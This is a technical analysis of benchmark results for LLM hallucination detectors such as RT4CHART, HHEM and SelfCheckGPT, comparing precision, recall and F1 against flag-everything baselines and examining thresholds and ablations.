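### Leaders that trail only on recall

The question-answering part of *RAGTruth* gives a more one-sided result. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the trained Mistral model scores highest on every measure except recall, where it scores lowest.

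| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral 7B | **64.4%** | 70.0% | **67.1%** | **87.4%** |
| Judge with three examples | 49.0% | 87.5% | 62.8% | 81.1% |
| LLM judge | 48.2% | 85.6% | 61.7% | 80.6% |
| Judge with improved prompt | 37.3% | **96.3%** | 53.8% | 69.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.3% | 91.9% | 34.6% | 38.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 20.9% | 93.8% | 34.2% | 35.8% |

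The Mistral model had an advantage because it was trained on other answers from the same dataset. The same kind of training didn't put it ahead on TRIVIA+, where Chen and colleagues had to leave out the longest 16% of the training examples.

Vukovic and colleagues found a similar pattern across all three *RAGTruth* tasks, which also include summaries and descriptions of businesses. RAG-HAT, a trained version of Llama 3 8B, had the best average F1, 78.0%, and the best precision, 82.4%. Its recall was 74.4%. GPT-4-turbo, prompted as a judge, had a recall of 96.1% but a precision of only 43.0%.

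### Leaders that trail only on precision

AWS compared four simple methods. The BERT stochastic checker, a self-consistency method that compares answers by their embeddings, has the highest F1. AWS reports accuracy, precision and recall averaged over three datasets. The F1 scores in the table are calculated from those averages, so they may differ from the average of the F1 scores on each dataset.

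| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT stochastic checker | **76%** | 72% | **90%** | **80.0%** |
| LLM judge | 75% | 94% | 53% | 67.8% |
| Token similarity | 47% | **96%** | 3% | 5.8% |
| Semantic similarity | 48% | 90% | 2% | 3.9% |

The BERT checker has the worst precision of the four detectors but the best score on every other metric. Its accuracy is only one point higher than the judge's, while its F1 is 12 points higher. The judge makes about as many mistakes in total but catches far fewer hallucinations.

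Token similarity has the best precision because it flags fewer than 2% of the items. AWS recommends using it to filter out the most obvious hallucinations before an LLM judge checks for the harder ones. At 3% recall, though, the filter would leave about 97% of hallucinations for the judge, so it would save very little work.

Yu and colleagues tested their own detector, RT4CHART, against four others on two corrected versions of the *RAGTruth* test set. RAGTruth++ has 408 answers, and RAGTruth-Enhance, which they relabelled themselves, has 2,675. RT4CHART used GPT-4o mini as its judge and flagged an answer if any claim in the answer failed.

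| Detector | RAGTruth++ precision | RAGTruth++ recall | RAGTruth++ F1 | Enhance precision | Enhance recall | Enhance F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 84.5% | **71.8%** | **77.6%** | 78.1% | **92.0%** | **84.5%** |
| Vectara's HHEM | **100.0%** | 26.9% | 42.4% | 89.4% | 60.8% | 72.4% |
| LettuceDetect | 92.1% | 23.3% | 37.1% | 90.7% | 54.5% | 68.1% |
| MetaQA | 94.1% | 21.6% | 35.2% | 85.3% | 10.2% | 18.2% |
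| SelfCheckGPT | 84.3% | 14.3% | 24.4% | **100.0%** | 16.7% | 28.6% |

RT4CHART has the best recall and F1 on both test sets, but its precision is fourth of five on RAGTruth++ and last on RAGTruth-Enhance. Yu and colleagues consider this the right balance for auditing, where a missed hallucination can do much more harm than an unnecessary check. They had to adapt three of the other detectors, including HHEM and SelfCheckGPT, to judge answers only against the supplied source, and the adapted versions may not perform as well as the originals.

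### Comparing F1 with the flag-everything rule

Working out the F1 of the flag-everything rule requires each test set's prevalence. When a comparison gives accuracy, precision and recall, the prevalence q follows from them:

q = (1 − accuracy) / [1 − R(2 − 1/P)]

For the plain judge on TRIVIA+, this is 0.251 / 0.724, or 34.7%. The result is almost the same for the other five detectors, as it should be, because all six were run on the same test set.

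| Test set | Prevalence | F1 for flagging everything | Best F1 | Detectors with a lower F1 than flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluMix | 50% | 66.7% | 84.0% | 0 of 7 |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 51.6% | 69.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Dolly | 43–45% | 60–62% | 66.7% | 0 of 5 |
| RAGTruth question answering | 18% | 30–31% | 67.1% | 0 of 6 |
| AWS datasets | 50–55% | 67–71% | 80.0% | 2 or 3 of 4 |
| DiaHalu, task-oriented part | 36% | 52.6% | 58.2% | 12 of 17 |
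| RAGTruth++ | 74% | 84.9% | 77.6% | 5 of 5 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | 60–62% | 75–77% | 84.5% | 4 of 5 |

The ranges for Dolly and the AWS datasets reflect small inconsistencies between rows of the published tables, due partly to rounding and, for the AWS datasets, to averaging.

In the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*, hallucinated answers are less common in the test portion than in the whole. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 1,706 hallucinated answers among all 5,767, or 29.6%. The results of Chen and colleagues imply that only about 160 of the 875 test answers are hallucinated, or about 18%. The rate in the training portion would then be nearly 32%.

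At the prevalence of the whole dataset, flagging everything would earn an F1 of about 45%, which would make SelfCheckGPT's 34.6% look much worse. At the test set's true prevalence, SelfCheckGPT scores about four points higher than flagging everything. That is still a poor result, since the tuned SelfCheckGPT detectors flagged more than three quarters of the answers and their AUROC was about 58%, not far above chance. Lipton and colleagues' result predicts this outcome for a weak detector tuned for F1.

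Two older methods did no better than flagging everything on the same questions. In figures that Vukovic and colleagues collected from earlier work, GPT-3.5-turbo as a judge had an F1 of 30.8%, and a method in which one language model cross-examines another had 30.1%. On TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues tested two versions of ReDeEP, which looks for signs of hallucination inside a Llama model as it processes the answer. The two versions scored 53.5% and 53.1%, less than two points above flagging everything.

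The baseline for accuracy on the *RAGTruth* questions is about 82%, which a detector would score by flagging nothing. The trained Mistral model beats this baseline. The plain judge falls below it, at 80.6%, because slightly more than half of its flags are false alarms, but its F1 is twice that of flagging everything.

Comparing detectors with a baseline that flags every answer changes the result most on RAGTruth++. Yu and colleagues don't report accuracy or the prevalence of hallucinations, but SelfCheckGPT's figures are enough to work out the prevalence. With 408 answers, its precision of 84.3% and recall of 14.3% fit only 43 correct flags and 8 false alarms, so 300 or 301 answers are hallucinated, about 74%. The results for HHEM and LettuceDetect fit 301 exactly, and those for RT4CHART and MetaQA are within about a tenth of a percentage point.

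Flagging every item as hallucinated gives an F1 above 77.6% when more than about 63% of items are hallucinated. On RAGTruth++, this would give an F1 of 84.9%, higher than any of the five detectors scored. Its accuracy would be 73.8%, compared with about 69.5% for RT4CHART.

RT4CHART is still more useful than the rule of flagging every answer, because 84.5% of the answers it flags are hallucinated, compared with 74% of all answers. Its balanced accuracy is about 67%, while the rule always gets 50%. Yu and colleagues also ran RT4CHART with a stronger model, GLM-4.7. That version does beat the rule on F1, with 88.7%, by flagging about 90% of the answers.

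The prevalence is less certain on RAGTruth-Enhance. Yu and colleagues found hallucinations in 676 answers where the original labels marked none, and counted 1.68 times as many hallucinated cases as the original labels did. These figures suggest a prevalence of about 62%, or slightly less if some answers originally marked as hallucinated were relabeled as free of hallucinations. At that prevalence, RT4CHART's 84.5% is well above the rule's 75% to 77%, but HHEM's 72.4% is below it.

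### One operating point for each detector

Most of these results describe each detector at a single threshold, and researchers chose the thresholds in different ways. Chen and colleagues tuned the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the trained Mistral model to get the best F1 on the test answers. They acknowledge that this may inflate the scores, and explain that prevalence differed between their validation and test sets. The LLM judges had no threshold to tune, but the plain judge still had the highest F1 on TRIVIA+. On Dolly, SelfCheckGPT beat the judge by 1.6 points, but the tuning alone could account for that lead.

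Other comparisons mostly used default thresholds. Emery and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for HHEM and Vertex AI Grounding. Yu and colleagues used Vectara's recommended 0.5 for HHEM, and chose 0.5 for SelfCheckGPT after trying several values on validation data. AWS advises customers to tune the threshold for each dataset but doesn't report the thresholds it used for its own results.

HHEM's default threshold may explain much of RT4CHART's lead over it on RAGTruth++. HHEM flagged 81 answers, all correctly, so it could have flagged more before its precision fell to RT4CHART's level. But one operating point doesn't show how many of the extra flags would have been correct. Sameni's formula puts HHEM's AUROC between 27% and 100%, and RT4CHART's, if it produced scores, between about 45% and 90%. The gap between the two detectors is only about four points in balanced accuracy, compared with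 35 points in F1.

Chen and colleagues report areas under the ROC curve (AUROC), but those figures don't solve the problem for LLM judges. A judge that gives only verdicts has one point instead of a curve, so its reported AUROC on TRIVIA+, 76.6%, is its balanced accuracy. SelfCheckGPT with Claude has an AUROC of 79.5%, calculated from its scores at many thresholds, but a balanced accuracy of 75.0% at the threshold chosen for F1. SelfCheckGPT therefore scores higher than the judge when its whole curve is used, and lower when only that threshold is used.

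The AUPRC figures, 74.2% for the judge and 61.7% for SelfCheckGPT, are more misleading. The judge's figure matches the area under two straight lines, one from 100% precision at zero recall to the judge's operating point, and the other from there to the point where everything is flagged. The first line credits the judge with combinations of high precision and low recall that it never achieved.

### Differences between judges and the age of the models

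Language models also differ in how readily they flag an answer. Vukovic and colleagues tested four models as plain judges on *RAGTruth*, using the same prompt for each. The table shows averages over the dataset's three tasks.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.2% | 69.0% | **68.7%** |
| Qwen3 235B | 50.9% | 94.0% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | **78.4%** | 54.7% | 64.3% |
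| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.2% | **95.4%** | 61.6% |

GPT-OSS has the best F1 but trails Llama on precision and both Gemini and Qwen3 on recall. It has 20 billion parameters, far fewer than Llama or Qwen3. It leads on F1 because its precision and recall are more balanced. Llama misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and about half of the flags from Gemini and Qwen3 are false alarms. These results can't separate a model's ability to recognize hallucinations from how readily it flags text.

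Many of these comparisons used old models as judges, and newer ones may well do better. Chen and colleagues and AWS both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Yu and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o mini. On the *RAGTruth* questions, GPT-4-turbo had a precision of 33.2% and a recall of 90.6% in the original tests, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet later had a precision of 48.2% and a recall of 85.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to better models and the rest to their carefully written prompt.

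Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tested detectors including HHEM and Ragas on 483 answers to questions from healthcare professionals, with official drug documents as sources. Ragas used GPT-5.2, one of the newest judges in these comparisons. Ragas was 62.0% accurate and HHEM was 53.6% accurate. Flagging nothing would be about 55% accurate, so Ragas did about seven points better than that and HHEM did slightly worse. Blue Guardrails compares Ragas with a weaker baseline, flagging everything, which would be about 45% accurate.

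Blue Guardrails' detector scored 94.4%, but the company tested it on its own benchmark, so its lead needs independent confirmation. None of these comparisons includes a judge from late 2026, and the four-model test gives no reason to expect a newer model to favour precision over recall, or the reverse.

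## Experiments that change one detector at a time

The detectors in a published comparison usually differ in several ways, including the underlying model, the prompt and the threshold. Any of these could explain why one has higher recall than another. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a detector and rerun it on the same data. Apart from random variation between runs, any difference in precision or recall is due to that change.

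Changing a detector can have two effects. It can make the detector flag more or fewer answers, which trades precision against recall just as moving a threshold does. It can also make the detector better at telling hallucinated answers from sound ones, so that it raises fewer false alarms at the same recall. If precision and recall both rise on the same data, the new version is better at that operating point. If one rises and the other falls, F1 can't show whether the detector has become better at telling the answers apart, because F1 often rises when a detector simply flags more of them.

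### How RT4CHART checks an answer

RT4CHART, the claim-checking system that Yu and colleagues built, works in four steps:

1. An LLM splits each sentence of the answer into claims that make sense on their own. It doesn't see the source, so it can't adjust the claims to fit. It keeps negations, quantities and words such as "may", because dropping them would change what the source has to support.
2. The system divides the source into overlapping chunks, normally 25 sentences long with 10 shared between neighbours. An LLM judge compares each claim with each chunk and labels it supported, contradicted or absent. One contradiction anywhere makes the claim contradicted. If there is none, one supporting chunk is enough. Otherwise the claim counts as absent.
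3. The judge checks each claim again, this time against the full source. If a chunk supported or contradicted the claim, the judge gets that chunk as a hint about where to look, but it has to find the evidence again in the full text.
4. The system flags the answer if any claim is contradicted or absent.

In the free-trial example, Yu and colleagues use chunks of only two sentences. Two of the three chunks support the claim that the trial lasts 14 days, and two contradict the claim that verification is not required. The evidence for the claim about the seven-day extension is scattered, so that claim is first labeled absent. The full-source check then changes the label to supported.

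### Removing the full-source check and the claim splitting

The table shows results for four versions of the system on the 408 answers in RAGTruth++. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming that 301 of the answers are hallucinated.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system with GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 71.8% | 77.6% | 37% |
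| Without the full-source check | 85.1% | 65.5% | 74.0% | 32% |
| One prompt, no claim splitting | **86.1%** | 63.0% | 72.7% | **29%** |
| Full system with GLM-4.7 | 80.8% | **98.3%** | **88.7%** | 66% |

On RAGTruth++, the full-source check mainly raised recall. It caught about 19 more hallucinated answers and added about five false alarms, so it changed passes to failures more often than the reverse. The free-trial example, in which the check prevents a false alarm, might have suggested that it would mainly raise precision.

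On RAGTruth-Enhance, the check raised recall from 88.1% to 92.0% and lowered precision from 81.1% to 78.1%, leaving F1 at 84.5%. About 43% of the extra flags were correct. Extra flags leave F1 unchanged when the share that is correct equals half the current F1, which here is about 42%.

Yu and colleagues credit claim splitting with most of the system's gain. This is convincing for locating errors, because GPT-4o mini's span-level F1 was only 8.1% when it had to mark the hallucinated text in a single prompt, compared with 40.4% for the full system. The case is weaker for whole answers, where all three versions with GPT-4o mini have a balanced accuracy of about 67%. If the scores in each version were normally distributed with equal spread, the means for sound and hallucinated answers would be about 0.9 standard deviations apart.

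The five-point rise in answer-level F1 therefore seems to come mostly from trading precision for recall. Flagging more answers easily raises F1 on RAGTruth++, where flagging every answer gives an F1 of 84.9%. Some of the difference may also be chance, since F1 had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across Yu and colleagues' three runs of the full system.

### Splitting the answer and the source differently

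RT4CHART normally extracts claims one sentence at a time. Yu and colleagues also tried having the LLM read the whole answer before listing the claims in it. These are the results on RAGTruth-Enhance.

| Task | Splitting | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | By sentence | 73.5% | **89.2%** | **80.6%** |
| | Whole answer | **75.5%** | 83.0% | 79.1% |
| Summaries | By sentence | 66.8% | **82.9%** | 74.0% |
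| | Whole answer | **71.6%** | 77.0% | **74.2%** |
| Descriptions from data | By sentence | 87.7% | **98.3%** | **92.7%** |
| | Whole answer | **90.2%** | 94.3% | 92.2% |

Splitting an answer sentence by sentence, rather than as a whole, raises recall by four to six points and lowers precision on every task. A little over half of the extra flags were correct for question answering and for descriptions, but only about 36% were correct for summaries, so F1 fell slightly there. Overall F1 was nearly the same, at 84.4% by sentence and 83.9% by whole answer. Yu and colleagues preferred splitting by sentence mainly because each claim then keeps a link to the sentence it came from, which the system needs to highlight errors.

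Chunk size had a different effect. The table adds the number of chunks that each setting would produce from a 100-sentence source.

| Chunk length (sentences) | Overlap | Chunks per 100 sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 18 | 63.6% | 89.5% | 74.3% |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 67.9% | 90.7% | 77.7% |
| 25 | 10 | 6 | 77.2% | **92.1%** | **84.0%** |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 76.8% | 90.4% | 83.0% |
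| 35 | 10 | 4 | 77.1% | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| 35 | 5 | 4 | **77.8%** | 90.9% | 83.8% |

Precision varies by 14 points and recall by less than three. With an overlap of 10, lengthening the chunks from 15 to 25 sentences improved both. Yu and colleagues explain that a chunk must be long enough to keep related evidence together. The rule for combining chunks probably adds to the problem. A single contradiction marks the claim as contradicted until the full-source check, and more chunks give the judge more chances to report one wrongly.

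### Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7

Yu and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger and more expensive model, for both splitting and judging. F1 rose from 77.6% to 88.7% on RAGTruth++ and fell from 84.5% to 79.5% on RAGTruth-Enhance. The operating point changed considerably on both sets, although they describe performance as "broadly stable". On RAGTruth-Enhance, recall rose from 92.0% to 99.2% and precision fell from 78.1% to 66.3%.

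GLM-4.7 flagged many more answers than GPT-4o mini on both datasets. On RAGTruth++, GPT-4o mini had missed 28% of the hallucinated answers, which left many to find, and about 72% of GLM-4.7's extra flags were correct. On RAGTruth-Enhance, GPT-4o mini had missed only 8%, and about 23% of the extra flags were correct. Flagging more answers therefore raised F1 on RAGTruth++ and lowered it on RAGTruth-Enhance.

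GLM-4.7's extra flags on RAGTruth++ were more accurate than random ones. Adding random flags to GPT-4o mini's until the false-positive rate matched GLM-4.7's 66% would have raised recall to about 85%, compared with GLM-4.7's 98.3%. Whether GLM-4.7 is better at the task is still unclear, because a more lenient prompt might have given GPT-4o mini similar recall and false-positive rates. Balanced accuracy is about 66% with GLM-4.7 and 67% with GPT-4o mini.

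### Why one bad claim favours recall

RT4CHART's last step, flagging the answer if any claim fails, pushes it towards high recall. Suppose the judge wrongly fails a sound claim with probability f. A sound answer with n claims passes only if all n claims pass. If the errors are independent, that happens with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so

false-positive rate for answers = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a 2% false-alarm rate per claim, the system flags 18.3% of sound ten-claim answers (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 33.2% of sound 20-claim answers. To flag only 5% of sound ten-claim answers, the judge would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per claim.

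The same rule raises recall. Suppose the judge catches 80% of bad claims, and an answer has b bad claims among its n. The system misses the answer only if the judge passes every bad claim and also raises no false alarm on the sound ones:

recall for answers = 1 − 0.2ᵇ × 0.98ⁿ⁻ᵇ

For a ten-claim answer, recall is 83.3% with one bad claim and 99.3% with three. The 83.3% includes about three cases in a hundred in which the system flags the answer by luck, because the judge passes the bad claim but wrongly rejects a sound one.

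A developer could require two failed claims instead of one before flagging an answer. In this example, the false-positive rate would drop from 18.3% to 1.6%. Recall would still be 90.9% for answers with three bad claims, but only 13.6% for answers with one. The rule for combining claims therefore acts as a threshold, even when the judge returns only verdicts.

#### When the errors are correlated

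Errors on claims from the same answer are unlikely to be independent, because a confusing source could lead the judge to get several claims wrong. False alarms then cluster in fewer answers, and the rule flags fewer sound answers than the formula predicts. If all the false alarms came from a tenth of the sound answers, where the rate was 20% per claim, the average rate would still be 2%, but the system would flag only 8.9% of sound ten-claim answers. If the judge always rejected either every claim in a sound answer or none, the system would flag 2% of them.

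Clustered errors also lower recall. With three bad claims, the judge misses all three less than 1% of the time if its errors are independent, but 20% of the time if it always misses them together. Correlated errors therefore weaken both effects of the rule, by an amount that depends on how strongly they cluster.

#### The rule on real answers

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a system that checks claims and then deletes or rewrites those that fail. They ran it on 916 *RAGTruth* answers that another detector had flagged. Human annotators had labelled 176 of these answers sound. The judge, Qwen-2.5-32B, caught 85.8% of the hallucinated claims and wrongly failed 27.1% of the others.

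At least one claim failed in 98.1% of the hallucinated answers, but also in 83.5% of the sound ones. The judge's balanced accuracy is about 79% on claims, but would be 57% on answers if every answer with a failed claim were flagged. Answers averaged 8.7 claims, so if the judge's errors were independent, about 93% of the sound answers would have had a failed claim. The actual figure could be lower because errors cluster in certain answers or because answers differ in length. The sound answers had also misled another detector, so they may be harder to judge than most.

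*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) compared a whole-answer check with its own claim-by-claim system, HallDetect. Both used the same entailment model, a small network that estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another. HallDetect flags an answer if the evidence against even one claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it.

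On news summaries, the whole-answer check had a precision of 83.3% and a recall of 51.7%. HallDetect had a precision of 58.0% to 64.3% and a recall of 96.1% to 100%, depending on which language model split the summary. It caught nearly twice as many hallucinations but raised five to seven times as many false alarms. F1 rose from 63.8% to between 73.4% and 77.1%.

Oukelmoun and colleagues argue that models miss errors in one part of an answer when they check the whole text at once. That is plausible, but HallDetect, unlike the whole-answer check, also divides the source into chunks of several sizes. They acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. It also doesn't show how much of the gain would have come from lowering the whole-answer check's threshold.

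### Moving the threshold and counting votes

Changing only the threshold moves a detector along its curve by definition. Mulakkayala and colleagues scored their claim judge at seven thresholds on 6,921 claims they could match to the human labels. The judge gives each claim a probability of being supported, and a claim fails if that probability is below the threshold.

| Threshold | Hallucinated claims caught (of 1,206) | False alarms (of 5,715) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
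|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 952 | 1,098 | 46.4% | 78.9% | 58.5% |
| 0.50 | 1,035 | 1,549 | 40.1% | 85.8% | 54.6% |
| 0.90 | 1,098 | 2,217 | 33.1% | 91.0% | 48.6% |

Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 caught 146 more hallucinated claims but also produced 1,119 more false alarms. The repair system used 0.50, which Mulakkayala and colleagues had fixed in advance. F1 was highest at 0.10, the lowest value they tried, so a lower threshold might have scored better.

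A judge that gives only verdicts can still offer a choice of operating points if several versions of it vote and the number of votes required is varied. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then checked the claims against European guidelines, using four ways of retrieving the relevant passages. The checks flagged 160 distinct claims, and an audit found that 59 of them contradicted the guidelines. The table shows how the results change as more of the four retrieval settings are required to flag a claim.

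| Settings that must flag the claim | Claims flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 160 | 36.9% | 100% |
| At least 2 | 110 | 41.8% | 78.0% |
| At least 3 | 75 | 50.7% | 64.4% |
| All 4 | 55 | **56.4%** | 52.5% |

Recall is 100% in the top row only because the audit was limited to claims that at least one setting had flagged. It left out any errors that all four settings missed.

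Masimov and colleagues also pooled three runs of the same setting, counting an error as caught if any run flagged it. Single runs had a recall of 35.6% to 41.2%, and pooling raised it to between 71% and 80%. They attribute the increase to inconsistent model output and recommend repeated runs. But each run seems to have started with a newly written answer, so an error that one run didn't flag may not have been in that run's answer. Checking one fixed answer three times could therefore produce a much smaller gain. Pooling also combines the false alarms from every run.

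### Setting a minimum precision

Some developers choose a threshold by fixing one measure and optimizing another. In *HALT-RAG*, Goswami and Kurra (2025) looked for the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a precision of at least 70%. Their detector combines two entailment models with simple measures of word overlap and length. They tested it on HaluEval, a benchmark in which half of the answers are hallucinated.

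| Task | Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.377 | 71.2% | 85.1% | 77.6% |
| Question answering | 0.395 | 98.4% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| Dialogue | 0.421 | 70.6% | 77.6% | 73.9% |

The 70% precision minimum seems to have mattered only for dialogue. If scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. For summaries, this is close to the threshold used, so the threshold would probably have been about the same without the minimum. For dialogue, half the maximum F1 of 73.9% is about 0.37, and the higher threshold of 0.421 suggests that some recall was lost to keep precision above 70%. For question answering, precision was far above the minimum.

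Goswami and Kurra then let the detector abstain on the roughly 10% of cases where its confidence was lowest. Precision rose from 71.2% to 79.8% for summaries and from 70.6% to 78.3% for dialogue. F1 changed by less than two points, but the published figures imply that recall fell from 85.1% to about 77% for summaries and from 77.6% to about 67% for dialogue, so much of the improvement in precision came from catching fewer hallucinations.

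### Precision at a required recall

Comparing detectors' precision at the same recall avoids matching one detector's strict setting against another's lenient one. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, the documentation for a tool that checks text against a company's files, reports precision at the same recall for four models. The test used 300 statements about Microsoft, Oracle and Ford, half of them unsupported or contradicted by the companies' financial filings.

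| Model | AUROC | Precision at 80% recall | Precision at 90% recall | Precision at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | **93.4%** | **81.3%** | **81.3%** | 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87.6% | 80.6% | 78.9% | **78.9%** |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.0% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 73.2% | 68.6% | 67.0% |

GPT-5 mini has the highest precision at 80% and 90% recall but drops to third at 95%, behind GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1. At 95% recall, GPT-4.1 mini would raise about 38 false alarms and GPT-5 mini about 43, so the new order depends on roughly five statements. GPT-5 is last at all three recall levels, by a much wider margin.

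GPT-4.1 has the same precision in all three columns, so accepting 80% recall instead of 95% does not reduce the share of flags that are false alarms. The most likely reason is that the model returns only a few distinct confidence scores, which leaves few useful thresholds.

OpenAI advises users to start at a threshold of 0.7, raise it to 0.8 or 0.9 to avoid borderline flags, and lower it to 0.6 to catch subtle errors. The results don't include the threshold used for each recall level, so users can't tell from them what precision and recall to expect at 0.7. The company's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* calculates precision at set recall levels from a user's own labelled examples.

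OpenAI repeated the test with document collections ranging from 1 to 105 megabytes. GPT-4.1 mini's precision at 95% recall fell from 85.1% with the smallest collection to 72.2% with the largest, and its AUROC fell from 91.4% to 80.2%. Since recall is fixed, the drop in precision means the precision-recall curve itself is worse at that point. OpenAI attributes the decline to searches that return similar but irrelevant passages. At 105 megabytes, GPT-4.1 had the highest precision at 95% recall, 74.3%.

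#### Medical questions

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer a medical question wrongly. Here "hallucinated" means factually wrong, and no source was supplied. The false-positive rates in the table are derived from the other figures.

| Model answering the questions | Answers that were wrong | AUROC | Precision at 50% recall | Precision at 90% recall | False-positive rate at 90% recall |
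|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron | 55.7% | 79.6% | **76.3%** | **73.9%** | 40% |
| PMC-LLaMA | 57.3% | 76.7% | 76.1% | 73.8% | 43% |
| BioMistral | 44.6% | 80.8% | 71.8% | 63.7% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 | 20.8% | **86.3%** | 58.3% | 41.4% | **33%** |

In Vankadaru and colleagues' results, the detector wrongly flags the smallest share of correct answers on Llama 3.1. Its precision is low there because Llama 3.1 makes far fewer mistakes for it to find. They conclude instead that the detector performs best on Meditron and PMC-LLaMA and produces more false positives on Llama 3.1.

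Meditron's precision falls by only 2.4 points as recall rises from 50% to 90%, but this small drop may reflect differences between the four sets of questions combined in the test. Meditron got more than 70% wrong on both medical exam sets but only 5% wrong on the large PubMedQA set. A rule that flagged every exam question without looking at the answer would have a recall of 95% and a precision of 73%, about as good as the trained detector. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested on one exam set at a time, the AUROC for Meditron was only 58% to 61%.

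#### Five operating points from fitted curves

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) also used a model's internal activity, this time to recognize wrong options in multiple-choice science questions. Three quarters of the options were wrong, so flagging every option would give a precision of 75%. They calculated five operating points from normal curves fitted to the scores.

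| Threshold | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 89.7% | 30.7% | 10.5% |
| −0.02 | 87.6% | 40.4% | 17.1% |
| 0 | 85.2% | 56.9% | 29.7% |
| 0.02 | 82.8% | 64.5% | 40.0% |
| 0.04 | 81.1% | 72.0% | 50.1% |

Precision stays above 80%, but at the most lenient setting the detector flags half of the correct options and still misses 28% of the wrong ones. Armstrong and colleagues note that precision is high because wrong options are common.

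The published means and standard deviations reproduce the rows for thresholds of −0.02 and 0 but not the others. They give a recall of about 26% at −0.04, 72% at 0.02 and 84% at 0.04. The general trade-off is clear enough, but these figures can't replace counting errors at each threshold.

### Changes that improve both measures

Most of the changes to RT4CHART traded precision against recall. Goswami and Kurra's ablations, run on summaries, did not.

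| Version of HALT-RAG | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | **70.5%** | **84.4%** | **76.8%** |
| Without word overlap and length | 69.4% | 83.1% | 75.5% |
| One entailment model instead of two | 69.1% | 82.0% | 75.0% |
| Without the contradiction signal | 67.3% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Without the entailment signal | 65.1% | 81.0% | 72.3% |

Removing any part lowered both precision and recall, so each part seems to help detect hallucinations. The gains from the smaller parts are only one or two points and were measured on a single benchmark.

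Better retrieval had a similar effect in the cardiology study. Masimov and colleagues first split the guideline tables into separate recommendations, which added nine correct flags and four false alarms. They then restricted the search to the guideline and section that each question came from. The number of flags stayed at 154, but six more were correct. This filter improved the detector, but it works only if the relevant guideline and section are known.

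A change that makes a detector's probabilities more accurate can also lower its recall at high precision. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) compares perplexity, which measures how unlikely an answer's words are according to a language model, with a score that combines drift and uncertainty. The combined score gave more accurate probabilities, cutting the average calibration error from 0.072 to 0.035. But at a precision of at least 95%, its median recall was 29.7%, compared with 36.6% for perplexity alone. A user who needs very few false alarms would do better with perplexity.

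### What one operating point leaves unknown

One pair of precision and recall scores per version is enough to show which version is better when one scores higher on both, as with longer chunks in RT4CHART or the section filter in the cardiology study. It isn't enough when recall rises and precision falls, as happened with RT4CHART's full-source check, the switch to GLM-4.7, and HallDetect's claim splitting. In each of these cases, the older version might have matched or beaten the newer one if its developers had set it to flag more readily.

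HallDetect and the whole-answer check both produce scores, so Oukelmoun and colleagues could have compared them at equal recall, but they tested only a threshold of 0.5 and left the full curves to future work. RT4CHART has no such threshold, but it records how many claims fail in each answer. Requiring two or three failures before flagging an answer would give stricter operating points without more model calls. If GLM-4.7 still caught more than 72% of the hallucinated answers in RAGTruth++ while raising only about 40 false alarms, as GPT-4o mini did, it would be the better judge at that setting.

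## Why the same detector scores differently on different test sets

Yu and colleagues tested LettuceDetect and Vectara's HHEM on RAGTruth++, where they rarely raised a false alarm but missed about three quarters of the hallucinations. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) tested them on DetectorEval, a set of legal conversations, where they caught nearly every hallucination, but about 70% of their flags were false alarms. The table includes two more test sets from the earlier comparisons.

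| Test set | LettuceDetect precision | LettuceDetect recall | HHEM precision | HHEM recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ | 92.1% | 23.3% | 100.0% | 26.9% |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | 90.7% | 54.5% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| HalluMix | – | – | 71.5% | 83.6% |
| DetectorEval | 30.6% | 96.9% | 27.9% | 98.4% |

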